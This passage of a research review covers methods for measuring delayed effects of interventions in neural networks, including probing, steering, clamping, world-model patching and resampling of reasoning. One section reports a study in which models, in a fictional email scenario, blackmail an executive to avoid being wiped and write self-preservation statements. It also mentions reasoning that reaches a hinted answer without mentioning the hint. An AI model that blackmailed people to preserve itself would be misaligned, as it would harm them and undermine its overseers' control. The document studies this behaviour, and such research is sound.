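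*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* measures distance in events instead of tokens. Four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories, with about 12 main events per story. Another language model labelled each event by whether it changed a character's inner state, a relationship, or the world of the story. Probes on the writing model's activations at the end of an event predicted the labels of at least the next four events better than guessing from the labels' overall frequencies.

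The probes were also compared with predictors given only the text written so far. The probes clearly outperformed these predictors on the next event, but not on any later event. The information they recovered about later events may therefore be no more than a careful reader could infer. For example, an unresolved quarrel makes a later change in a relationship likely, whether or not the model has already selected an outcome for the quarrel.

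The study then steered two of the models along the direction that its probe used to predict changes in relationships. In OLMo-3.1-32B, strong steering raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and steering the other way lowered it by 24. Doubling the strength increased these shifts to 26 and 33 points, but 7 of the 100 stories steered upwards then contained no events. Gemma-4-31B had the best probe scores of the four models, but a smaller pilot failed to control it. Steering in either direction reduced the share of relationship events at higher strengths, and much of the text broke down.

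As in Xun's experiments on the Pythia models, a direction that decoded well did not necessarily control the output. In Gemma, the steering may also have used the wrong layer or strength. The success in OLMo does not show delayed use, because the steering was applied at every token, much as Bush and colleagues repeated their edits at every step in Sokoban.

### Looking for a path the model rejects

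A model may also represent a future that it never writes. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for such representations in Gemma-4-31B and argues in detail for caution. The model read the rules of a small graph and chose between two actions, A and B. Each action led through a series of states with arbitrary labels, and one led to a better reward. Sion tested whether the activations just before the answer contained the second state on the path the model was about to reject.

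The probe had to pick this state from six candidates. The graphs came in pairs with the same best action but a different rejected path, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe was right about both graphs. Independent guesses would get both right 2.8 percent of the time. Sion fixed the probe and the criterion for success in advance and opened the test data once. The probe was right on 2.0 percent of 293 pairs. A simple predictor that used no activations, only seven features of the prompt and the model's choice, was right on 19.5 percent.

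Sion found that the probe could detect very little, so its negative result is little evidence that the model does not represent the rejected path. The probe compared the activations with a fixed vector for each label, taken from outside the prompt, and could not reliably identify even states that the prompt gave explicitly. When Sion replaced these vectors with the model's activations at the places where it had read the labels, the best version was right on about 69 percent of pairs in the development data.

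This success was just as hard to interpret. Each graph had only two states at the second step, one on each path, so a decoder could identify the state on the chosen path and name the other one. Sion built a decoder that did this, and it scored 82 percent, higher than the probe. A decoder could therefore score high without any information specific to the rejected path, and more data would not have resolved this problem.

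Sion then redesigned the graphs. The rejected path now split in two, with one branch leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the two graphs in a pair swapped these branches. The prompt mentioned both candidate states before the lines that differed. Because the model processes text in order, its activations for the candidates were identical in both graphs. A decoder that used only these activations and the model's choice would give the same answer for both graphs and be right exactly half the time. A decoder could do better only by using other information, such as the activations just before the answer.

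Sion also changed the statistical test. The original plan was to count pairs in which both answers were right and to treat 25 percent as chance. But a decoder with no information about which graph is which still gets both right half the time if it always gives them opposite answers. In simulations, such a decoder produced a false positive every time under the original rule. Before collecting the new activations, Sion switched to counting single graphs, with 50 percent as chance.

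The first run with the new graphs gave 47.9 percent. But the probe also failed a sensitivity check, because it identified the first state on the chosen path only 40 percent of the time and the plan required 80 percent. Sion classed the result as inconclusive. With more training data and a different layer, the probe passed the check with 89 percent and identified the continuation of the chosen path 76 percent of the time. It identified the continuation of the rejected path 52.1 percent of the time, which is not clearly different from chance (p = 0.18). It reached 70 percent when the lines that differed came before the candidate states in the prompt. In that order, the candidates' own activations could already reflect the difference.

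The last null result is more informative than the first because the same probe had found comparable information about the chosen path. But Sion tested only one kind of probe at one token of one model, and the model could have held the rejected path in another form or elsewhere in its cache. Sion also did not intervene on the activations, and the task ended after a single letter, so the model had no later step in which it could have used the rejected path.

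The experiment was also too small to rule out a weak signal. If the true accuracy were about 52 percent, a new test with 600 groups of graphs would have had only about a 35 percent chance of detecting the signal, and Sion decided not to run that test.

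## Which parts of the system carry a change forward

An intervention can change what an agent does many steps later even if the agent stores nothing for that long. Suppose a researcher alters a value in the agent's hidden state at step 4, while it is in the corridor, and this makes it turn into a side passage. At step 40 it therefore faces a different row of doors and opens a different one. The altered value may have disappeared from the hidden state by step 5, leaving only the agent's location to carry the change from then on.

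A late effect therefore shows that some part of the whole system preserved a change, but not which part. There are three kinds of carrier:

| Carrier | Agent in a grid world | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Internal memory | Hidden state | Key–value cache |
| Emitted output | Its last action, if the network receives it as input | Text it has written, including notes |
| Environment | Its location, opened doors, moved objects | Files, replies from tools and people |

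An altered hidden state can reach a later action by two main routes:

- Through memory: hidden state → next hidden state → … → later action.
- Through output and environment: hidden state → action now → surroundings → later observation → later action.

A language model takes its own output as input, so its second route doesn't have to involve any surroundings. If an alteration at token 4 makes the model write "the key is blue", the model can still use those words at token 40, regardless of what has happened to the altered activations.

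### Holding outputs and observations fixed

A researcher can isolate the memory route by clamping the other carriers, which means recording the actions and observations of the unaltered run and imposing them on the altered one. At each step, the altered network still computes the action it would take, and the researcher records that action but doesn't send it to the environment. Any later difference must then have travelled through the network's memory.

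For example, suppose an agent controls a dial. At each step it reads the dial, adds a number m from its memory, and turns the dial to the total. The dial stays where the agent leaves it, while m halves at every step. A researcher raises m by 1 and compares the settings that the agent chooses in the altered and unaltered runs:

| Difference in the chosen setting | Lag 0 | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Much later |
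|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing clamped | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| Dial readings clamped | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Memory clamped from lag 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent soon forgets the change, but the dial preserves it indefinitely. At lag 2, the two clamped effects add up to 1.25, which is 0.5 less than the total effect of 1.75. The missing 0.5 stayed in memory for one step and then moved into the dial, so each clamp blocked it. Even in a system this simple, the total effect can't be split into separate memory and environment parts.

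With a language model, a researcher can keep the text fixed while letting the cache change, then compare the probabilities of later tokens. Rofin and colleagues did this over ten tokens. Maar and colleagues did roughly the reverse. They took words from a steered line and had the model complete them without the preceding line, so only the words could carry the effect of the steering.

A clamped run can become unnatural, because the altered agent may choose to turn left and then receive the view that follows a right turn. If the network keeps track of its own position, its memory would then contradict its observations, and its later behaviour may partly be a response to the contradiction. A language model has the same problem if it must continue from words it would almost never have written. Clamping changes nothing until the agent's choices in the two runs first differ, so it does no harm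 before then. In the original example of the key, it is harmless for the whole walk to the doors.

Clamping can also remove the effect a researcher is looking for. An altered agent might walk into a room that contains a trigger if left to run freely, but clamping keeps it out, so the altered information looks unused. The researcher needs a free run to test whether the alteration has an effect and a clamped run to trace how that effect passes through the system.

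### One correction in a world model

A world model is a network that predicts what an environment will look like after each action and then uses its predictions to make further ones. The actions come from outside the model, so a researcher can hold them fixed without making the run unnatural. The change can still travel through the model's memory and the images it generates.

In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a single internal correction to such models and measured how much it improved later predictions. The three models were DIAMOND, which generates each image from the previous four; DreamerV3, which has a recurrent state; and STORM, a transformer with a cache. Each model predicted three environments: Crafter, a survival game on a grid of tiles; Cartpole, in which a pole balances on a moving cart; and CoinRun, a platform game.

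Each run began with real images, and the model then made four predictions on its own. In the edited run, the researchers changed some of the model's activations during the next prediction and made no further changes after that. The unedited run used the same actions and random numbers.

The main edit, a reference patch, replaced the model's activations with those it computes from real images instead of from its own predictions. The patch therefore uses information that would not be available in practice, and it measures how much a correction at that point in the network can achieve. In DreamerV3 and STORM, the patch changed only the numbers from which the model samples its description of the current scene (its "latent"), and left the recurrent state and the cache unchanged.

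The researchers scored each predicted image from 0 to 100 by how well its tiles, cart and pole, or terrain matched the real ones. If q(h) is the score h steps after the edit, the two measures are

immediate gain = q_edited(0) − q_untouched(0),

sustained gain = ⅛ Σ [q_edited(h) − q_untouched(h)], summed over h = 1 to 8.

They averaged both measures over 229 test events, excluding the few later images they could not score. These measures resemble the lag-k effect but are narrower, because they count only changes that make a prediction better or worse. An edit that moved a platform from one wrong place to another could have a gain of zero even though it changed the output.

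In one CoinRun event with STORM, the reference patch immediately raised terrain accuracy from 72.2 to 96.4 percent. Eight steps later, accuracy in the edited run had fallen to 70.0 percent, below where the untouched run started, but it was still 8.7 points higher than the untouched run's 61.3 percent. The researchers chose this event because it shows the pattern clearly. Across all CoinRun events, STORM's immediate gain was about a quarter as large.

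The table gives the average gains from the reference patch in percentage points. Each cell shows the immediate gain, the sustained gain, and the gain at the eighth step alone.

| Model | Crafter | Cartpole | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | 15.2 / 10.8 / 8.0 | 6.0 / 9.0 / 12.7 | 7.6 / 4.1 / 1.5 |
| DreamerV3 | 2.7 / 1.2 / 0.7 | 0.5 / 0.9 / 0.9 | 1.1 / 1.2 / 1.2 |
| STORM | 8.3 / 3.6 / 2.0 | 12.1 / 8.9 / 8.1 | 6.2 / 3.4 / 2.7 |

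The sustained gain was positive for all nine pairs of model and task. In five pairs it faded as the window lengthened from one step to eight: all three models on Crafter, and DIAMOND and STORM on CoinRun. For DIAMOND on Cartpole, the gain at the eighth step was twice the immediate gain.

An immediate test can even give the wrong direction for a patch's effect. When Yao and colleagues took the reference for DreamerV3 on Crafter from images eight steps too old, the patch made the edited prediction 0.5 points worse but improved predictions over the next eight steps by an average of 0.4 points.

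On Crafter, the patch to STORM also had a larger sustained gain when the actions after the edit varied a lot (4.8 points) than when they varied little (2.2 points). The two cases used different events, so the actions may not explain all of the difference.

### Where the correction is after one step

To find the carriers, the researchers restored one component of the edited run to its value in the untouched run, one step after the edit. They then let the run continue to step 24 and averaged the gain over steps 9 to 24. The loss from restoring component c is

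L(c) = gain of the edited run − gain after restoring c.

If restoring a component removes most of the gain, the later effect depended on that component. As a check, restoring both components together recovered the untouched run exactly.

The results for the reference patch on Cartpole illustrate the three models' different answers:

| Model | Later gain | After restoring the newest part | After restoring the older part |
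|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | 12.9 | −1.2 (newest image) | 12.0 (three earlier images) |
| DreamerV3 | 1.2 | 1.1 (sampled latent) | 0.1 (recurrent state) |
| STORM | 5.5 | 2.4 (sampled latent) | 2.7 (cache) |

DIAMOND has no hidden state that lasts from one image to the next. The newest image carried nearly all of the correction, so the model's output was also its memory. In DreamerV3, the correction entered through the sampled latent, but the next update copied its influence into the recurrent state, and one step later the latent hardly mattered. The part of a network where an intervention enters can therefore differ from the part that carries it forward.

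In STORM, restoring either the sampled latent or the cache removed about half of the gain. The sampled latent goes directly into the next prediction, while the cache holds earlier latents, so each can preserve some of the correction when the other loses it.

This method clamps a component for one step and then releases it. In DreamerV3, the edited recurrent state can alter the sampled latent again at the next step. Restoring the latent therefore tests only whether the effect depended on it at step 1, and its later role remains untested.

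Restoring one component also creates a mixture that the model would not normally produce, which may explain why restoring DIAMOND's newest image left its predictions worse than with no edit. To measure the damage from mixing, the researchers repeated some tests with random edits of the same size. For DreamerV3 on Cartpole, restoring the recurrent state led to a loss of 1.1 points after the reference patch and 0.15 after a random edit. For STORM on Cartpole, both losses were clearly larger than after random edits. STORM's differences on Crafter were uncertain, and DIAMOND had no random-edit controls. The evidence that STORM has two carriers is therefore much stronger for Cartpole than for the other tasks.

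### Editors trained on later images

The reference patch needs the real images, so Yao and colleagues also tested ten editors that infer a correction without them. The reference patch had a larger sustained gain than the best editor in eight of the nine pairs. Many of the editors' gains were too small to distinguish from zero.

One of the ten, Immediate LoReFT, learns an edit confined to a few directions and tries to minimise the error in the edited image. The researchers made a second version, Delayed LoReFT, which instead minimises the average error over the next four images:

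loss = ¼ [error(1) + error(2) + error(3) + error(4)].

The world model's weights stay fixed, but the gradient passes back through its later predictions to the editor. Later errors train a network to store information early through the same mechanism.

Delayed LoReFT beat the immediate version in three of nine pairs on immediate gain, in five on the eight-step average, and in six on the average over steps 17 to 24. The clearest success was DIAMOND on Cartpole, where the eight-step gain rose from 0.3 to 3.2 points, although the immediate gain was only 0.3 points.

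The three exceptions at the longest horizon were DIAMOND on CoinRun, DreamerV3 on Crafter and STORM on Cartpole. For DIAMOND on CoinRun, the delayed editor made the edited image 8.7 points worse and had a negative eight-step gain. For STORM on Crafter, the delayed editor counted as an improvement over steps 17 to 24 only because it did less harm than the immediate version. Several of the other differences were small, so six wins out of nine is weak evidence for a general rule. The DIAMOND result on Cartpole is stronger, with a 95 percent interval of 1.6 to 4.2 points for the improvement over eight steps.

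### Four directions that redirect twelve steps

The memory route is easier to examine in a simpler world model. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained recurrent networks to predict two discs that move around a square arena and sometimes collide. After the intervention, the network ran for 12 steps with every action set to zero. It received no new observations and did not take its own predictions as input, so only its hidden state of 192 numbers could carry the change forward.

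The researchers wanted to change one disc's velocity in the network's memory and have the network predict the resulting motion. For 1,024 cases, they compared the hidden state after a normal observation with the state after an observation in which the disc had a different velocity, and found the few directions that best captured the differences. They then fitted a formula that takes the positions, velocities and desired velocity change and computes how far to move the state in each direction. At test time, they added the computed shift to the state once and let the network run.

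One or two directions were not enough. Four directions met all the criteria in at least two of three networks, and the researchers then tested the method, without further adjustment, on three new networks. Two of the new networks passed both with and without collisions, and the third failed only without collisions. Random changes of the same size did not pass in any of the three. A change fitted for step 7 also worked at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9 without refitting.

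Without the controls, a similar attempt to change a disc's position would have seemed to work. The predictions met the basic accuracy criterion in all three networks tested, but they also met it after a random change and after no change. The experiment therefore gave no evidence that the edit had its intended effect.

It would be natural to suppose that the network stores the new velocity in those four directions for 12 steps. But Liu and Chen estimated that only about 2 to 3 percent of the change's strength stayed within them after a single step. In *Compact but Moving*, the same researchers followed the rest (Chen and Liu, 2026). They measured the difference δ(k) between the altered and unaltered hidden states after k steps. For small changes,

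δ(k) ≈ J(k−1) … J(1) J(0) δ(0),

where J(i) is the matrix that gives the effect of a tiny change in the state at step i on the state at the next step. In a linear network every J would be the same matrix A, and this would reduce to the earlier formula A^k δ. Here the matrices depend on the state, so they differ from step to step and from one run to another.

The researchers applied the same matrices to the four original directions, which gave a new set of four at each step. They then calculated how much of the squared size of δ(k) lay in the original set and how much in the moving one, for three networks:

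| Steps after the change | In the original four directions | In the four moved directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8–13.7% | 86.9–97.4% |
| 12 | 1.4–10.6% | 87.8–98.3% |

The change therefore stays within a few directions, but those directions differ from step to step. The delay line was a smaller example of this, since its single 1 was in a different unit at each step. A researcher who found the four directions at step 7 and ablated them at step 12 would remove very little of the change, and might wrongly conclude that the network no longer used it.

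Chen and Liu also tested whether the change still worked when moved to a later step. They took the unaltered state at that step, added the change that the matrices predicted, and let the network continue. Across nine networks, this typically recovered 74 to 103 percent of the improvement from the original patch. A value above 100 percent means the restarted run came closer to the target than the patched one. The result also held in three LSTMs, another recurrent design, using six directions instead of four, but for these they computed the initial change from the target state itself, which makes the task easier.

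The linear approximation, which used a single matrix to predict how the full-sized patch would affect the next eight outputs, had a typical error of 19 to 116 percent of the actual effect. The error was larger when the edit changed whether or when the discs collided. Both papers study small networks in a simple simulation, so they don't show that goals or plans in large models occupy only a few moving directions.

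### Handing a value from one latent step to the next

The carrier can also change from step to step in language models that reason in hidden vectors, or latent steps, instead of words. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer transformer to reason this way with a method called CODI, in which the model learns to match the internal state of a version of itself that writes out its reasoning. The model takes six latent steps between the question and the answer.

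One task gives the model three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and asks for s₃, where

s₂ = x₁x₂ + 1, s₃ = s₂x₃ + 1,

and both results are remainders after division by 50. With 3, 7 and 4, s₂ is 22 and the answer is 39. With 5, 2 and 4, s₂ is 11 and the answer is 45. The two questions share their last number, so if a researcher copies a vector from the second run into the first and the answer changes from 39 to 45, that vector carried s₂.

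Probes could read s₂ almost perfectly at all six latent steps. However, swapping in another question's vector produced that question's answer in 90.1 percent of cases at the marker that opens the latent steps, and in 0.5 percent at the fifth step.

The researchers then looked at which positions the model reads when it produces the answer. When they blocked its attention to the latent steps and to the markers on either side, accuracy fell from 100 to 3.8 percent. They then unblocked one position at a time:

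| Position | Swap produces the other answer | Accuracy if the model can read only this position |
|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Step 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Step 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Step 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Step 6 | 0% | 28% |

Swapping the opening marker has the strongest effect, although the model gets almost nothing from reading the marker directly. The marker probably passes the value to the latent steps, where the model reads it. A swap at the marker happens before the model computes those steps, so it can change all of them. A swap at the fifth step leaves the four earlier copies in the cache unchanged.

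The horizon can't explain why the fifth step has a smaller effect than the opening marker, because the fifth step is closer to the answer. A longer window wouldn't help either, because the task ends with the answer. The time of the intervention matters as well as the horizon. As with the repeating cycle, testing the copy at step 5 would also require blocking or changing the earlier copies.

The last input, x₃, affects the answer through the answer position instead of the latent steps. When Liang and Pan changed x₃ and then restored the original activations at the latent steps, the model never recovered the right answer. Restoring them at the answer position after the second layer brought accuracy back to 100 percent. A researcher who intervened only on the latent steps could find that s₂ matters but would miss the effect of x₃.

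Larger models also respond unevenly to changes at different latent steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* set one of six steps to zero in models with up to 4 billion parameters. For several models, this changed roughly 10 to 20 percent of answers or more on school mathematics problems, and steps in the middle of the sequence often had the largest effect. On common-sense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10 percent of answers.

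The paper also measured how much each step t influenced each later step s. It altered step t, had the model answer early from step s, and recorded how much the model's probabilities for the correct answer shifted. In models that write out their reasoning, the strongest influence usually went from one step to the next. In the latent models, it often skipped steps and in some cases went from an early step straight to the last. A test at the next latent step could therefore miss a step's main effect.

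Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to switch between written and latent reasoning. They report that the latent computation that matters for the answer is concentrated in the single update when the model enters latent mode. An intervention on a later latent step could therefore come too late to have much effect.

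## How effects fade, get repaired or grow as the window lengthens

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can easily vary the horizon. After changing a sentence of the reasoning, they can make the model answer immediately or let it finish reasoning first. Waiting can reveal effects that don't appear in an immediate answer, but it also gives the model time to undo the change and accidental differences time to grow.

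### Forcing an answer early

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared the two tests on ten hard mathematics problems. Their model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, solved each problem between 25 and 75 percent of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, and the solutions averaged 144 sentences.

In the short test, they interrupted the model after each sentence, added the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and had the model complete them. They did this 100 times per sentence. A sentence's forced-answer importance is the difference between the answers the model gives just before it and just after it.

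In the long test, the model wrote the rest of its reasoning 100 times with the sentence in place. It also did so 100 times starting just before the sentence, so that it had to write a new one there. Bogdan and colleagues kept only the runs in which the new sentence had a clearly different meaning, because a paraphrase would reveal little about the original. They then calculated

counterfactual importance = D(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original sentence),

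where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a)/q(a)], summed over the possible answers a.

It is zero if the two distributions are identical. The forced-answer measure uses the same formula for the answers before and after the sentence.

One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each base-16 digit takes four binary digits, so five of them take 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. At sentence 13, the model began to convert the number to decimal. It then got 419,430 and used that to calculate the correct answer. The chance of a correct final answer had been falling since sentence 6, and it rose sharply at sentence 13. Forcing the model to answer right after sentence 13 did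 not reveal this turning point, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

The table shows how this can happen, using invented numbers for the sentence that states the decision to convert and a later one that contains the calculation.

| | Decides to convert | Calculates the result |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer is 19, before → after the sentence | 5% → 5% | 5% → 95% |
| Forced-answer importance | 0 | 2.65 |
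| Final answer is 19, different → original sentence | 40% → 90% | 90% → 90% |
| Counterfactual importance | 0.75 | 0 |

The calculation gets no counterfactual importance because a model that has decided to convert will do the calculation anyway, even if it has to start again by another method.

The real results followed this pattern. Calculations had the highest forced-answer importance, but with resampling, plans and expressions of doubt (including decisions to backtrack) mattered more than calculations and recalled facts. An 8-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

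A forced answer is a good test of what the model could answer if it stopped reasoning at that point. On some tasks, it is close to the later answer. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model's forced answers to forecasting questions matched its most common answer after free reasoning 67 percent of the time. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses early answers to find when a model settles on its final answer, typically after a single pivotal step. Cutting the reasoning short on this basis removed up to 55 percent of the text with little loss of accuracy. In the base-16 problem, however, the model made the decisive plan well before it could give the right answer.

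A sentence with high counterfactual importance can decide how one run ends even when the model could have done just as well by another route. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compared continuing from a point in the reasoning with starting again, using the same total number of tokens. Only 1 of 178 cases showed an advantage from continuing that a fresh start couldn't reproduce.

### Ideas that come back

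If a researcher removes the decision to convert to decimal, the model may make the same decision three sentences later. The final answers will then hardly change, and the decision will look unimportant even if the model can't solve the problem without it.

Suppose a model answers correctly 90 percent of the time with an idea and 20 percent of the time without it. If the idea returns in 80 percent of runs after a researcher removes it, accuracy will be 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76 percent. The measured effect is then a drop of 14 percentage points, whereas keeping the idea out permanently would lower accuracy by 70.

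Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure how persistently ideas return. They remove a sentence, let the model continue, and search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If it is similar enough, they add one to the idea's resilience score and resample from that point. They repeat this until no similar sentence appears or they reach a fixed limit.

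They then defined a stricter importance measure, which they call counterfactual++ importance:

importance++ = D(answers when the idea never returns ‖ answers after the original sentence).

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails. The assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. For each of four models, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail, then resampled 100 times at each sentence.

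All kinds of sentences had similar importance under the ordinary measure, but plans stood out under the stricter one. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had almost no effect, with an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003. They were also the easiest to remove and disappeared after roughly one to four rounds. Macar and colleagues suggest that the models write such statements to justify a decision that has other causes, but they don't consider this definitive, because a model's internal values may differ from what it writes.

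The stricter measure could exaggerate the effect of the blackmail plan because it selects runs by what the model wrote after the intervention. It compares the originals only with runs in which no such plan returns, and some of those may have taken a harmless course for another reason. Replacing the plan each time it reappears and keeping every run in the comparison would reduce this problem.

A model can repair a change more easily still when the rest of the reasoning is already written. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that altering single steps in finished reasoning revealed little about their roles, since the model could recover the right answer from the other steps. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models given finished reasoning rely mainly on the answer stated in it. But when models were stopped partway through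 their own reasoning, the answer was rarely available early on and emerged gradually. A step can therefore be necessary while the model is writing its reasoning, even if removing that step afterwards has no effect.

Agents can also recover lost information from their surroundings. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) deleted an agent's old reasoning to save computation but kept its actions and their results. In one experiment, they hid an error message that the agent had already seen. The agent ran another command and got the same error, whereas an agent that could still see the message went straight to editing the file.

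In one experiment, deleting an agent's latest reasoning lowered its score from 0.87 to 0.76. After the agent saved the relevant code to disk, clearing its reasoning left the score unchanged, but the agent then wrote 2.5 times as much new reasoning. An experimenter who recorded only the score would have concluded that clearing the reasoning had no effect.

### Small changes that redirect a run

The effect of a small change can also grow. The change can lead to one different action, which leads to a different observation, which can change later actions in turn. Wang and colleagues deleted random portions of an agent's reasoning throughout 80 tasks in programming, office work, security and web use. Each request to the model includes the history so far, so they measured the total amount of input text across requests.

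| Reasoning deleted | Reduction in total input | Average reward (62.7 with no deletion) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53.7% | 68.0 |
| 10% | 60.5% | 67.6 |
| 20% | 44.0% | 67.6 |
| 40% | 51.2% | 67.6 |
| All | 63.6% | 71.8 |

Deleting 5 percent of the reasoning cannot by itself halve the total input, so most of the reduction must have come from the agent taking different steps. The reduction also did not grow steadily with the amount deleted. Wang and colleagues' method, which removes the most predictable 80 percent of reasoning blocks, reduced input by only 17 percent on the same tasks.

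The rewards show why late differences should be interpreted cautiously. Four quite different random deletions each raised the average reward by about 5 points, so the gain probably had little to do with what any particular passage contained. The average also combines a rise of 17 to 28 points on security tasks with a fall of 2 to 14 points on programming tasks. The agent chooses its words partly at random, so some of these differences might have appeared between two unaltered runs.

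Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how quickly two runs can separate. Suppose that, whenever the histories are still identical, the altered and unaltered agents' probabilities for their next action differ by at most ε. (More exactly, ε bounds the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two agents give to any set of actions.) Over K steps, the distance between the distributions of whole runs is then at most

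1 − (1 − ε)^K.

If ε is 1 percent, this upper limit is 10 percent after 10 steps, 63 percent after 100 and 99 percent after 500. Real runs may stay much closer together, but a change that is barely detectable at the next step could come to affect nearly every long run.

An effect can also grow in a definite direction. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions, they took one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, along with the first part of this reasoning, and had it finish the reasoning 100 times.

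The more of the reasoning the researchers supplied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Some increase was expected because they had selected reasoning that ended with that answer, and even reasoning that reached it by chance would probably lead the model towards it. The gradual rise is more informative because it suggests that the hint influenced many small decisions instead of one.

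### Telling a specific effect from general disruption

An intervention's effect can be compared with that of a random change of the same size. Bogdan and colleagues identified "receiver heads", attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. Removing the 512 strongest, out of 1,920 heads in total, cut the model's accuracy from 64 to 28 percent. Removing 512 other heads from the same layers cut it to 37 percent, though the two sets had to overlap in a few late layers. So most of the loss came from removing that many heads, whichever they were, and only about 10 points were specific to receiver heads. With 256 heads removed, the two results were too close to distinguish.

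Matching the size isn't always enough, because the model may respond differently to a change it would never have produced itself. Macar and colleagues took a model's reasoning about blackmail and inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concern or other reasons to reconsider. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other contexts had little effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail. When the model itself had generated sentences with the same kinds of meaning at that point, inserting them had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The pattern also held at randomly chosen positions.

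On mathematics problems, however, the model continued as before after 32 percent of its own sentences but only 9 percent of the handwritten ones. A fair control should therefore resemble the real intervention in both size and how natural it is for the model.

Using the same random numbers in both runs removes much of the accidental variation. Suppose a model writes "yes" with 70 percent probability, and an intervention raises this to 72 percent. If each run draws its own random number, their answers will differ 41 percent of the time. If they share a number between 0 and 1, and each writes "yes" when the number is below its probability, their answers will differ only when the number falls between 0.70 and 0.72, which happens 2 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues' proof pairs the runs' choices in a similar way.

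Sharing the numbers works well only until the runs first differ. After that, the same numbers select words in different contexts and no longer keep the runs similar, so the researcher still needs to average over many pairs of runs. The researcher can hold the text or observations fixed to test whether the altered information has an effect apart from this divergence.

Shared random numbers also provide a simple check. The two runs of a neural network should be identical before the intervention, so any earlier difference would point to a mistake in the experiment. *Striatum supports fast learning but not memory recall*, a study of learning in mice, used a related test. If a success on one trial changed the animals' behaviour, the change should appear only after that trial. When the researchers reversed the order of the comparison, the apparent learning disappeared.

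The most persuasive evidence is a correct prediction about how the behaviour will change. In the example of the coloured key, suppose there are four doors and a researcher changes the stored colour from red to blue. An agent that is merely confused might choose any of the three wrong doors, so about a third of its errors would lead to the blue one. If nearly all of its errors lead there, general disruption is a poor explanation.

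Bogdan and colleagues have a signed measure that could test such predictions in written reasoning. They take the probability that a later sentence appears with an earlier one present and subtract the probability that it appears without it. In a problem about counting the digits in page numbers, the sentence "So, the difference is 187 − 98 = 89" raised the probability of several later checks by 16 to 28 percentage points. An earlier sentence that added up the 4s lowered the probability of one later recheck of them by 22 points. The researchers picked these examples afterwards, so the examples illustrate the measure but do not confirm a prediction.

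### Different windows in an experiment on mice

Neuroscientists face the same choice of window when they stimulate an animal's brain. In optogenetics, they genetically modify neurons to respond to light and then switch them on or off with a laser. *Nonparametric Causal Inference for Optogenetics* (Loewinger, Levis and Pereira, 2024) reanalyses an experiment in which the laser triggered dopamine release on a random 75 percent of the occasions when a mouse adopted a particular pose, such as rearing or grooming. The experimenters wanted to see whether the mouse would learn to adopt the pose more often.

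Loewinger and colleagues found no significant difference between the stimulated and control groups in the total number of times mice adopted any of the six poses. They then examined the effect of an opportunity for stimulation one, two or three trials earlier. Stimulated mice became less likely than controls to adopt the pose, significantly so for five of the six poses at one or more of these lags. The effects tended to fade over the three trials. Slower, positive effects also occurred, and these could offset the fast ones in a whole-session total.

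The laser also affected the control mice, although their neurons didn't respond to light. Laser light can heat the brain, for example. Comparing stimulated mice only with mice that received no light would therefore have mixed this side effect with the effect of dopamine.

In another analysis, Loewinger and colleagues counted the opportunities for stimulation in five successive trials, then compared windows of 1, 5 and 10 trials afterwards. The outcome was whether the mouse adopted the pose at least once within the window, so these were not separate measurements at lags 1, 5 and 10. The general pattern was similar for all three windows, but some effects changed in size or in whether they were statistically significant. A researcher who tried several windows and reported only the best could therefore have misled readers.

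Measuring whether a behavior occurs at least once can make a brief effect look smaller as the window grows. Suppose a mouse has a 10 percent chance of adopting a pose on each trial, and stimulation raises this to 20 percent on the next trial only. In a one-trial window, the effect is 10 percentage points. In a ten-trial window, the chance of seeing the pose at least once rises from 65 to 69 percent, so the effect is only 4 points. Stimulation changes the next trial by the same amount in both cases, but over ten trials the mouse would probably have adopted the pose anyway.

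Measuring effects in separate windows can reduce this problem. *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time*, another study of stimulation, reports movements during the laser, after it and over the whole trial. The researchers gave trials without the laser imaginary start and end times, with the same distribution as the real ones, so that they compared similar moments in trials with and without the laser.

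### A procedure for choosing a window

No single length suits every network, but a researcher can make the choice less arbitrary and a null result easier to interpret:

1. Before looking at any results, choose the outcome and the moment when the network is most likely to use the information. For the coloured key, these are the choice of door and the step at which the agent reaches the doors. If the moment is unknown, list the inputs that might call for the information and make sure the runs include them.

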